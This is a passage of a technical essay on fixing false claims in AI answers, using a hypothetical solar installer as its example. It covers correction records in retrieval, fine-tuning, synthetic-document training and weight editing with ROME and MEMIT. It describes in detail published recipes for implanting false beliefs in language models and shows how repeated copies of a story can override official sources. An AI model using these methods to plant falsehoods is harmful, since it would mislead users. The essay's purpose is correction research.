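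Recent models usually accept a text in the prompt, even when it contradicts what they have learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested models on 450 questions, each preceded by one false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), by the same author, tested eight models with instructions to answer only from the document, and they followed the document in 95% to 99% of cases. ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark, had already shown that models often give up correct knowledge when a retrieved text is wrong.

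This explains how a single blog post could produce the lawsuit claim. It also suggests that a correction record should work at least as well as these false sentences did, because the record is true and the model's own answer is wrong. The evidence for this second point is weaker. Jeripity Venkata reminded Llama 4 Maverick of its earlier answer in the same message as the new text. The model adopted the new text 83.0% of the time when its earlier answer had been wrong and 56.6% when it had been right. The other four models showed no significant difference, three of them because they followed nearly every text. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) reports that accurate texts corrected models' wrong memories in over 80% of cases on average. Models ignored outside evidence more often when the fact was one step in a longer chain of reasoning.

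The instruction accompanying the text had a larger effect than anything else Jeripity Venkata varied. When the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document in 6.1% of cases and Claude in 7.6%, but DeepSeek V3 still followed it in 70.8%. An operator that tells its model to distrust web pages may therefore cause it to ignore the operator's own correction, unless the prompt clearly separates correction records from ordinary search results.

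Models also follow the new text less often when they have already answered the question earlier in the conversation. In that case, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. The rates were 72% and 71% for the best-known third of subjects, but about 95% for both models for the most obscure third. A small solar company belongs with the obscure subjects, so the model should still usually follow a record that arrives after it has said "2009".

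How changeable a fact is may matter too. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models resist new text most consistently on facts that change over time, and that changeability predicts resistance better than the subject's popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but tested stable facts, such as directors and authors, and used a cruder measure, the number of edits to a subject's database entry. If the effect is real, the model may resist a correction to the lawsuit record more than one to the founding year, because a company's legal situation can change, unlike its founding year.

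The more plausible a text is, the more readily models accept it. *Task Matters* (2025) counts a contradiction as plausible if it fits common sense and basic logic. Jeripity Venkata reports that plausible contradictions in that study cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% on tasks that required the model's own knowledge. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used only questions that all five could answer and wrote realistic documents supporting a wrong answer. In most of the multiple-choice tests, the models chose the document's answer more than half the time, and only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. In realistic writing tasks, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones.

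So a model will usually use a believable record without comment, whether the record corrects an error or introduces one. The reasoning of Gemini and the two open models often included the conflict, but their answers left it out. An operator with access to the reasoning could search it for such conflicts to find records that contradict the model's weights.

Claude models don't always accept what they read. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models report a document's claim as written. When documents in an official style contradicted what Claude Sonnet had learned, it reported them faithfully in 66.7% of cases, but in only 10.3% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. It often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. With step-by-step reasoning, it reported even documents with correct claims faithfully in only 42.4% of cases, because some of those claims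 were counterintuitive. Models probably scrutinize full documents more than the single sentences in Jeripity Venkata's test. A surprising correction, such as one to the accepted dose of a medicine, may therefore need more support in the record than a correction to a founding year.

### When other pages disagree

In a live product, the model usually reads the correction record alongside other sources. If a second blog has copied the lawsuit story, the search may return both. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied this situation in *Whose Facts Win?*, testing 13 open models on invented people, companies and places so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed on one detail, with a source named for each. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They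 also preferred a table with a named source to one without. A correction record should therefore name the court or register it relies on.

Repetition could cancel the models' preference for the government source. When the prompt showed the same table twice, attributed to two different social media accounts, all 13 models switched from the government's version to the repeated one. The effect was nearly as large when both copies came from the same account, so the repeated text mattered more than the number of independent sources. When Schuster and colleagues listed both accounts above a single copy of the table, the models still preferred the government's version.

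Two copies of a false story may therefore outweigh one official record. Asking the models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Merging near-identical passages before they reach the model is probably more effective, though Schuster and colleagues warn that duplicates are harder to recognize in real collections than in their tables. The experiment forced the models to choose between two short answers. A commercial model that writes freely may instead report that sources disagree. For the lawsuit, even that would be a poor result, since it leaves the company under suspicion.

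### When the record does not reach the answer

A high follow rate helps only if the record is in the prompt. Let *p* be the recurrence rate before the patch, *r* the share of relevant questions for which the record reaches the model, and *f* the share of those in which the model follows it. If the model otherwise answers as before, the new recurrence rate is

$$R=p\,(1-rf)$$

For the founding year, *p* is 0.6. With *r* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.98, the rate falls to about 0.07, so about 7 in 100 users still see the wrong year. Six of those seven see it because the record never reached the model. Improving retrieval would therefore help much more than rewording the record.

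One common cause is that the system doesn't search. Many chatbots search only when the model or a separate program classifies a question as needing it, and a simple question about a founding year may not be classified that way. The operator can avoid this by checking the correction records for every question, even when the system doesn't search the web. Follow-up questions are another cause. "And when did they start?" doesn't name the company, so the system has to compare the records with the whole conversation, not just the latest message. A request for "solar installers near me, with founding years" doesn't name the company either, and the claim first appears in the model's draft, so the system has to check the draft as well.

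Guo, Sun and colleagues use a check of this kind in *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*. In their example of a failure, the model is asked about the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and answers "Mozart", but the search fetches a record that Saint-Exupéry wrote *The Little Prince*. The system wrongly treats this as a contradiction and switches to Saint-Exupéry, so every later step builds on the wrong name. To prevent this, a small separate model compares the draft answer with the record, and if it judges them unrelated, the system keeps the draft answer.

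Stale copies can also bring back a claim that the operator has already removed. The search index may hold the old version of a page, and some products store answers to common questions and reuse them without running the model. After a correction, the operator has to clear both kinds of copy, then repeat the original questions in fresh conversations and check which version of each page the system fetched.

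### Accurate pages about two namesakes

A model can give a false answer even when every page it draws on is accurate. Forrester (2026) calls this entity conflation in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, an article prompted by two German rulings on AI answers. Suppose a different firm, Alder Valley Solar Leasing, operates in a neighboring state, and that state's attorney general sued it in 2023. A search for "Alder Valley Solar lawsuit" returns an accurate court notice about the leasing firm and an accurate profile of the installer. The model combines them and reports that the state sued the installer.

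In this case the operator has no page to correct, and removing the court notice would hide a fact about the other company. The correction record has to name both companies and give details that tell them apart, such as the home state, address or registration number. The system can also label each retrieved passage with the company it describes before the model reads it.

The patch can also cause the opposite error. If a question about the leasing firm triggers the installer's record, the model may deny a real lawsuit. Tests of the patch should therefore include the same questions about every known namesake, including some for which the correct answer is "yes".

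### Cost in time and context length

SCR makes answers slower, mainly because the model has to judge the fetched records before it starts answering. In tests by Ren and colleagues, a 50-token answer took 1.67 seconds with SCR and 0.83 seconds with an edited-weights model, which runs at normal speed. The delay should matter less for long answers, since the model judges the records only once. Increasing the stored records from 100 to 1,000 and the fetched records from three to ten raised the time only to 1.81 seconds and barely changed the memory the chips needed.

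The prompt also stays short, however many corrections the operator stores. The system reads three short records, perhaps 120 words in total, to decide which one applies, then puts at most one in the model's prompt. The operator can store a new record in almost no time and delete it just as quickly when it is out of date.

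## Fine-tuning the model on the correction

The wrong founding year for Alder Valley Solar is in the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights, so unlike a notice or a correction record, the fix also reaches people who use the model through the API or another company's product.

The lawsuit claim came from a web page, so the model's weights probably don't need correcting. Fine-tuning on badly worded documents could even teach the model the claim.

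### What the training objective rewards

Fine-tuning lowers a number called the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the training text. For an example made of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, it is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{k=1}^{n} m_k \log P_\theta(a_k\mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1})$$

The factor *m*ₖ is 1 for tokens that the model has to learn to write and 0 for tokens that it only reads. Setting it to 0 is called masking, and developers usually mask the user's question and train on the answer. After each batch of examples, the software computes the gradient ∇*L*, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the other way:

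$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Suppose the operator trains on a single example, the question "What is Alder Valley Solar's founding year?" with the answer "2014". The model initially gives 2014 a probability of 0.3, so the loss is 1.20 if the year is one token. A few steps later, the probability is 0.99 and the loss is 0.01. The model may have learned when the company started, or only to write "2014" after that exact question, or to write it after any question about a founding year, including one about Alder Valley Roofing. The loss is the same in each case, so training on a single question and answer teaches the model to produce the string "2014" more reliably than it teaches the fact.

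Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that a model can memorize a text without being able to answer questions about it. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models could recite the texts almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, reworded and with the sentences reordered, they answered 96.6% correctly. Rewording alone raised the score to 41%, and shuffling the same six sentences five times raised it to 70%.

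To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's internal state as it processed a biography. When the model had trained on one version of each biography, the classifier could hardly predict the employer until just before the text named it, because the model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person. When the model had trained on five shuffled versions, the classifiers could predict nearly every fact as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

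A commercial model has already been trained on many varied texts about companies, so using a single wording of the correction may do less harm. Allen-Zhu and Li found some support for this. When they varied the biographies of only some people, accuracy improved for the others too.

### Paraphrases and question-and-answer sets

The obvious remedy is to write the correction in many ways, but whether the name or the description comes first matters as well as the wording. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". When they gave the description and asked for the name, accuracy was close to zero. The model was almost always right when it had the same training texts in its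 prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them.

Training on "The attorney general did not sue Alder Valley Solar" may therefore not fix the answer to "Which solar companies did the attorney general sue in 2023?" Lampinen and colleagues closed most of the gap by having a model write additional training examples. They prompted it to rephrase and reverse each sentence. In a separate prompt, they gave it the whole training set and had it infer what followed from combining one document with the rest. Splitting longer documents into separate sentences also helped in the celebrity test, but it worsened results on a set of facts that formed a connected hierarchy.

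A question-and-answer set for the founding year should therefore contain several kinds of example:

- the direct question in many wordings, some of them inside longer conversations
- reversed questions, such as which local installers started in 2014
- questions that depend on the year, such as the company's age in 2024
- questions about Alder Valley Roofing and other similar names, with their own correct answers
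- ordinary requests on other subjects, answered by the model as it was before training

The last two kinds keep the correction from spreading. When Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept facts from its prompt, they used ordinary requests with the original model's answers for this purpose. The operator should also keep some wordings out of the training set, because a model trained on every test question will pass whether or not it has learned the fact.

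Writing paraphrases is expensive when there are thousands of facts to teach. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper way to vary the training text when manuals and technical documents state each fact only once. During training, the method replaces a random subset of the input tokens with other tokens but leaves the tokens to be predicted unchanged, so the model gets a different altered copy each time. An operator correcting a single fact hardly needs this method, because paraphrasing one fact costs little.

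Repeating a small training set many times takes the fewest resources, but *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) reports that memorizing a few documents often makes a model much worse at unrelated tasks.

### Synthetic-document fine-tuning

Instead of practising answers, the model can read about the fact in thousands of documents, much as it learned most of what it knows. This is synthetic-document fine-tuning. Anthropic uses it in training Claude, though to teach the principles in Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave, and not to correct single facts. The most detailed published recipe for facts is the one that Slocum and colleagues used to implant false ones in Llama 3.3 70B:

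1. They write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, with background and consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbook chapters, then ideas for documents of each type, and then writes them.
3. The model criticizes and revises each document once. A second revision brings no further gain.
4. They put a short tag in front of every document and mask the tag, so that the model reads it but doesn't learn to write it.
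5. They mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train on the mixture.

The documents averaged about 500 tokens each and 20 million in total, and cost about $80 per fact to generate with Claude Haiku 3.5 or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. Fewer documents can be enough, since the implanted belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 of them. For plausible facts, repeating a smaller set several times worked about as well. Sutradhar and Roger trained for one pass on 10,000 documents per fact.

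Slocum and colleagues varied the documents to see what mattered. Consistency with the description and plain statements of the fact helped a lot, whereas realism made little difference. It didn't matter whether the documents named real experts, invented experts or none. Paraphrases of the description did as well as varied documents on direct questions about the fact, but much worse on questions about its consequences.

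Unlike in the experiments, a model asked to write 10,000 articles about a real, small installer will invent customers, revenues and quotations, and training on those could replace one falsehood with hundreds. The operator can tell the model to use only verified facts and leave out names it can't support, and can use the revision step to delete any unverified claims that remain. If realism and expert names add as little as these findings suggest, the documents should be almost as effective with these restrictions.

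The tag and the web pages in the recipe help keep the fact out of unrelated conversations. After training on synthetic documents alone, one of Slocum's models answered a general question about how US regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases by bringing up the specific drug from its training documents. The tag is a cue that appears with such documents but not in normal chats. Using the tag and the web pages together made these mentions much rarer, though still somewhat more common than in the original model.

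The recipe doesn't retrain all the weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix *W*₀ frozen and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*:

$$h_{\text{out}}=W_0x+BAx$$

Here *x* is the list of numbers entering that part of the model and *h*ₒᵤₜ is the list leaving it. The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full training would adjust about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 64 adjusts about 524,000, or 3% as many. Slocum and colleagues normally used rank 64. An adapter of rank 1 did much worse after one pass through the documents but caught up after ten. If the operator keeps the adapter in a separate file, removing the adapter undoes the correction exactly.

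Some providers of rented models accept only chats as training data. Slocum and colleagues faced this restriction with the GPT-4.1 models and trained them on synthetic conversations, which worked very well. In a direct comparison on Llama, conversations worked as well as documents if the loss covered both the user's and the assistant's words. The usual practice of masking the user's words weakened the effect.

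How much training a correction needs depends on the probability the model already gives the true answer. In experiments that trained models on false statements, the probability a model gave a statement in a multiple-choice question before training predicted fairly well how deeply training would implant it (*r*² was near 0.6 on most tests). The model's own rating of the statement's plausibility was a weaker predictor. An operator can measure the same probability for the true answer before deciding how many documents to write. A model that already gives 2014 a probability of 0.3 should need fewer documents than one that gives it 0.01, though these experiments did not test true corrections.

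### Questions and answers or documents

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about documents. They first trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its training data ended, and after 40 passes it answered only 11% of questions about the articles correctly. They then built nearly 700 fine-tuned versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, varying the format of the training data, the kind of fact and the number of facts, and gave each version six kinds of test.

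Question-and-answer pairs were among the best training formats, and encyclopedia-style articles were among the worst. The pairs beat the articles even when the test was to fill a gap in an article. But for questions that needed several steps of reasoning, worked examples of reasoning were the best training data, though scores stayed fairly low.

Documents probably worked for Slocum and colleagues mainly because they used far more text than Zhao and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues allowed about 10,000 characters of training text per fact, or roughly 2,500 tokens. Slocum and colleagues used 20 million tokens for each implanted story, about 8,000 times as many, and saw little effect below a million. Zhao and colleagues also expect different results when fine-tuning is large enough to resemble the original training.

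The documents also differed in how much text they devoted to each fact. An article in Zhao's experiments might mention 20 facts about a plant species in passing, many of them numbers, while Slocum's documents all focused on the same story. A question-and-answer pair shares the advantage of Slocum's documents, because nearly all its tokens concern one fact, and it names the subject just before the answer.

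Differences between the tests may also explain some of the gap. Zhao and colleagues required the exact fact, such as 578 donors. Slocum and colleagues had a judge decide whether each answer better fit the false story or the true one, and excluded unclear answers. A model that had learned only the gist of the story could pass the second test but fail the first.

Slocum's result with conversations makes a real contradiction less likely, since the two formats performed equally well once there was enough text. An operator can use both. A few hundred question-and-answer pairs are a sensible first attempt at correcting the founding year, and the operator can add varied documents if the model gives the right year but still reasons from the wrong one. Neither study tested this combination on a real error.

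Zhao and colleagues found that numbers were harder to teach than other facts, and that the wrong answers were usually of the right size. After training, the model may therefore give another wrong founding year, such as 2012 or 2016, and a test that only checks that it no longer says "2009" would count this as a success. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the training data grew in proportion. Each correction will probably work less well if an operator saves up thousands for one training run.

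### When the training documents say the claim is false

Slocum and colleagues found in 2025 that a clear warning does surprisingly little to stop a model from believing a false story it is trained on, so training on the story with a warning attached may not work as a retraction. They began every document with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, and in one version they also listed the false parts. The warnings weakened belief in the most absurd claims but hardly affected belief in the plausible ones, even when the text was labelled "a fake document from Makebelievistan". When asked about the documents directly, the models easily recognized them as false.

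Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) studied the effect systematically in *Negation Neglect*, a paper named after it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on documents about six fabricated claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They then asked the model 50 questions about each claim to measure its belief rate.

| What the model was given | Belief rate |
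|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents marked as false | 88.6% |
| Marked documents in the prompt, without training | 15.3% |
| Training on marked documents that also gave the true version | 39.9% |
| Training on documents with the denial inside the sentence | 0% and 7% |

Training on documents without warnings raised the belief rate by 89.9 percentage points, and training on documents with warnings raised it by 86.1, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase. The warnings were strongly worded. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, quotes one that calls the described achievement, the preparation for it and every detail "entirely untrue".

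The 15.3% in the prompt condition shows that the model could mostly understand the warnings when it read them. The problem arises in training, and the loss function may explain why. A document about Sheeran's victory may contain 500 tokens that describe it and 50 that deny it. Training makes all of them more probable, so it mostly reinforces the claim that Sheeran won. When a user later asks about the race, the model still associates Sheeran with the gold medal but no longer has the warning in front of it. Penman also suggests the imbalance in length as a possible cause, but doesn't test it. According to Penman's summary, Mayne and colleagues found that there are weights with which the model heeds the warning, but that continued training moves it away from them and towards treating the claim as true.

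The last row of the table fits this explanation. In "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 metres", the model has to predict the token "not" at the point where a false sentence would have a different word, so it can't reduce the loss on that sentence by learning that he won.

Adding the true version more than halved the belief rate, but it was still about 40%. This is a particular problem for retractions, which have no true version to supply and depend on the wording of the denial.

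The model's answers almost never supported the six claims beforehand. If a model's answers already support a claim, training it on documents that repeat the claim under a warning would probably strengthen that tendency.

### Wording the training documents

Suppose that a different model has learned the lawsuit claim in its weights, so that the operator does need to train it away. A harmful training document would be:

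> Warning: the following report is false. In 2023 the state attorney general sued Alder Valley Solar. The complaint accused the installer of misleading homeowners about their savings, and the case drew wide attention in the trade press. Warning: none of these events took place.

The two middle sentences train the model to write about the lawsuit, and they add an accusation that it may not have known before. A sound document would be:

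> Alder Valley Solar is a solar panel installer founded in 2014. The state attorney general did not sue the company in 2023. As of December 1, 2026, court records show no lawsuit by the attorney general against it.

Every sentence in the second document is true even when read alone. This is simple to check, and a language model can do it for thousands of training documents. The sentence "The claim that the attorney general sued Alder Valley Solar is false" is also true as a whole, but the model being trained has to predict "the attorney general sued Alder Valley Solar" before it reaches "false". The results above don't settle whether this form does harm, so it is safer to write "The attorney general did not sue Alder Valley Solar."

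The same applies to the founding year. "Alder Valley Solar started in 2014, not 2009" gives the right year first and denies the wrong one in the same sentence, but most examples can leave out 2009.

Training a model on too many denials can also have a side effect. After 10,000 documents saying there was no lawsuit, the model may start mentioning lawsuits whenever the company comes up, as Slocum's model did with the drug. Most of the documents should therefore be accurate profiles of the company that never mention lawsuits. Training on these profiles also makes a sentence about a lawsuit less likely, because the probabilities of all possible next sentences add up to 1 and the profiles make other sentences, such as those about warranties or opening hours, more likely.

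Users will still ask why the attorney general sued the company, so the training set needs some of these questions, paired with the answer that no such case is on record. The operator should mask these questions from the loss so that the model is trained to respond to the false premise but not to generate it. If a question contains nothing false, training on both the question and the answer may work better, as it did for Slocum and colleagues.

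The safety of a related proposal may also depend on masking. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) recommends fine-tuning models on a controlled amount of labeled false claims, each paired with a fact-checker's correction, so that they learn to reject falsehoods. Training the model to write only the correction, with the claim as input, resembles the masked questions above. But if the loss also covers the claim, the label may help as little as the warnings did.

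### Penman's repair

An operator can't always keep a falsehood out of the training text. A batch of recent web pages may include the trade blog's story along with much that is useful. Penman's method, called Goggles, is meant for such cases. It leaves the documents unchanged and changes the gradient, so that the model learns both their content and that the content is fictional.

A set of small networks does this, one for each part of the model that has an adapter. During training, each network reads the numbers entering the adapter, the adapter's current output and the gradient arriving there, and adds a correction to the gradient before the weights change. The networks first have to learn which corrections to make:

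1. Penman wrote about 40,000 documents on 4,000 invented or falsified subjects, with about ten questions on each.
2. A "teacher", which is the original model with a prompt explaining that the claims are fictional, answered the questions.
3. A "student" adapter trained on the documents, without any warning, while Goggles edited its gradients.
4. Penman compared the student's answers with the teacher's and adjusted Goggles to bring them closer.

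The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With ψ for the settings of Goggles and φₛ for the student adapter after a short stretch *s* of training, the quantity to reduce is

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi)=\sum_s\left[\mathrm{KL}_{\text{claim}}(\phi_s)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{locality}}(\phi_s)\right]$$

The first term covers questions about the claims. The second covers unrelated questions, which the student should answer as the original model would. λ was set to 1. Once trained, Goggles works on new documents without a teacher. It is active only while the adapter is being trained, so the finished adapter runs like any other.

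Penman tested this on Qwen3-8B, using two of Mayne's fabricated stories that Goggles had not been trained on. After training on documents marked as false, the model treated the Sheeran claim as false in 22% of answers and the claim about an invented Portland dentist as false in none. With Goggles and documents without warnings, it treated the claims as false in at least 90% of answers about Sheeran and 76% of those about the dentist. On 74 other invented people and things, with much shorter training runs, the rate was about 90% or higher with Goggles, compared with 12% or less with marked documents. Scores on two general benchmarks did not change measurably.

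Training Goggles took about 190 hours of computing time on H100 chips, and it works only for one model, one adapter design and one label, such as "fictional". Penman warns that the model may not learn the label if the later training uses a lower learning rate than Goggles was trained with. The method has been tested only once, on a model with 8 billion parameters. "Fictional" is also an awkward label for a retraction, because a model that uses it may still describe the lawsuit to the user in detail.

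In-context distillation, a simpler method that Penman used for comparison, looks more practical for a single claim. It also has a teacher with an explanatory prompt, but trains the student directly to match the teacher's answers. It did at least as well as the basic version of Goggles, scoring at least 90% for Sheeran and 100% for the dentist. Every new subject needs its own questions and teacher answers, which would be a burden with thousands of subjects but is manageable for one.

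An operator that has already written a good correction notice for the system prompt can use it to produce training data. It can collect the model's answers with the notice in place, remove any that are wrong or mention the notice, and train the model to give the remaining answers without it. Penman's student was learning the false documents at the same time, but an operator can leave those out, which should make the task easier.

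## Editing the weights that produce the claim

Weight editing uses a theory of where a model stores facts to compute one small change to the weights that should replace a single fact. In fine-tuning, the training process determines which weights change. Weight editing needs no training documents, and the edited model runs as fast as before. It was designed for errors like the wrong founding year of Alder Valley Solar, which is in the model's weights.

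### A layer as a store of keys and values

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token of text, and each of its layers in turn adds to those numbers. A layer consists of attention, which copies information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The network's first matrix, followed by a simple nonlinear step, produces a list of numbers *k*. Its second matrix, *W*, turns *k* into the output *v* = *Wk*.

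Editing methods treat *k* as a key and *v* as the value stored under it. When the model reaches the end of the name "Alder Valley Solar", the key represents the company and the value represents the information the model retrieves about it. One matrix can hold many such pairs, but they affect each other unless their keys are perpendicular.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the layers that recall facts. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal states. They then added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. With the noise still in place, they restored the recorded states one at a time. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the name recovered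 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes processing the subject's name. Others dispute that a fact has such a definite location. Ren and colleagues cite the view that each fact is spread across many neurons, each of which is also involved in many other facts. If so, any edit also affects other knowledge.

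### How ROME writes a new fact

Meng and colleagues tested their theory with an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). For the founding year, it would work like this:

1. The software runs the model on short texts that end with "Alder Valley Solar", each with a different random beginning, and averages the keys at one middle layer. The average is the key *k*\*.
2. It searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model continue "The founding year of Alder Valley Solar is" with "2014". The search also penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Alder Valley Solar is a", so that the company remains a solar installer. No weights change in this step.
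3. It replaces *W* with a new matrix *Ŵ* that maps *k*\* to *v*\* and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of *K* be the keys already stored and the columns of *V* their values. The new matrix has to

$$\text{minimize }\lVert \hat W K-V\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_*=v_*$$

Write *C* for *KKᵀ*, which records how often the stored keys point in each direction. If the original matrix was already the best fit to the stored pairs, then *WC* = *VKᵀ*. Adding the constraint with a list of multipliers Λ changes this condition to

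$$\hat W C=VK^{\top}+\Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first condition from the second leaves (*Ŵ* − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*\*ᵀ, and so

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Substituting the new matrix into the constraint gives the formula for Λ. Its numerator is the difference between the value the operator wants and the value the model gives now. The change to *W* is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column of numbers multiplied by a row. Nobody has a list of the keys stored during training, so ROME estimates *C* from a sample of Wikipedia text.

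A two-dimensional example shows how an edit can spread. Let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, *k*\* = (1, 0) and *v*\* = (0, 1). The model currently returns (1, 0) for this key, so Λ = (−1, 1), and the new matrix is

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), as required, and the perpendicular key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). But the edit also unintentionally changed the output for the key (0.8, 0.6), which could represent Alder Valley Roofing, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4).

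The matrix *C* reduces this effect for common keys. Suppose the sample text contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.8, 0.6) nine times. With this *C*, the same edit changes the output for (0.8, 0.6) only to about (0.61, 0.79), but the rare key (0, 1), whose output the first version did not change, now gives about (1.02, −0.02). ROME therefore protects keys that are common in its sample by allowing larger changes to rare ones. A small roofing firm hardly ever appears in Wikipedia, so it gets little protection.

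A ROME edit can also change other facts about the company itself. In a sentence that begins with the company's name, the model computes the key before it reaches the words that show whether the sentence is about the founding year or the head office. Both facts then depend on the new value *v*\*, but the search in step 2 protects only the general description of the company.

In ROME's first tests, Meng and colleagues used it to make 2,000 separate false edits from CounterFact to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the prompts were reworded. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was more probable than the new one in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did as well on the edited facts, but only 10.3% of the similar subjects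 kept their answer. These figures use CounterFact's lenient scoring rule, described earlier.

Text generated by the edited models showed weaknesses that the scores had not captured. Fifteen volunteers found text from models edited with ROME somewhat less fluent than text from models edited with a constrained form of fine-tuning, though more consistent with the new fact. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will generate plausible new claims with no basis in evidence. They also found that ROME edits a fact in one direction only, so correcting the model's completion of "The company founded in 2014 is" would take a second edit. They built ROME to study how models store facts and did not intend it as a practical way to train large models.

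Step 2 requires a correct answer as its target, and the lawsuit claim has none. An operator could use "never happened" as the target for a prompt about the lawsuit, but this would link the company's name to a denial, and the model might then mention the lawsuit unprompted. The evaluations described below all test edits that insert a new fact, so their scores are weak evidence of how well an edit can retract a claim.

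### MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND

ROME requires the new key to give exactly the new value. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, relaxed this requirement so that they could make thousands of edits at once. Their method, MEMIT, adds the new pairs to the old ones and looks for the best overall fit. With the new keys in a matrix *K*₁ and the gaps between wanted and current values in *R*, the change to *W* is

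$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

*C*₀ is the estimate of the old keys' directions, multiplied by a number that sets how much the old pairs count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) says the main difference between the two methods is that ROME imposes the new fact as a strict condition, while MEMIT treats it as one more error to reduce. In the example above, with *C*₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT moves the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, and each layer closes part of the remaining gap.

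*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a stricter form of protection. Before applying a change, it removes every component that would alter the output for the keys it wants to preserve. If *P* is the matrix that does this, the edited layer satisfies

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$$

where *K*₀ holds the preserved keys. Mathematicians call the directions that remain available the null space of those keys. If (0.8, 0.6) is the preserved key in the example, the edit can use only the perpendicular direction (0.6, −0.8). The key (1, 0) can still give (0, 1), and the roofing firm's output stays exactly (0.8, 0.6). If the preserved keys pointed in every direction, there would be no room for an edit, so in practice AlphaEdit treats directions that ordinary text hardly uses as free.

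MEND replaces the formula with a small trained network. The gradient for each weight matrix, computed on the sentence with the right founding year, breaks down into pairs of vectors. MEND's network takes these vectors and returns adjusted ones, which form the change to the weights. It learns from many practice edits, with a penalty for altering unrelated answers. The operator has to train a new network for each model. In Meng's tests of MEND on GPT-J, the edited model favoured the new answer on 97.4% of the original prompts, nearly as many as with ROME, but on only 53.6% of reworded prompts.

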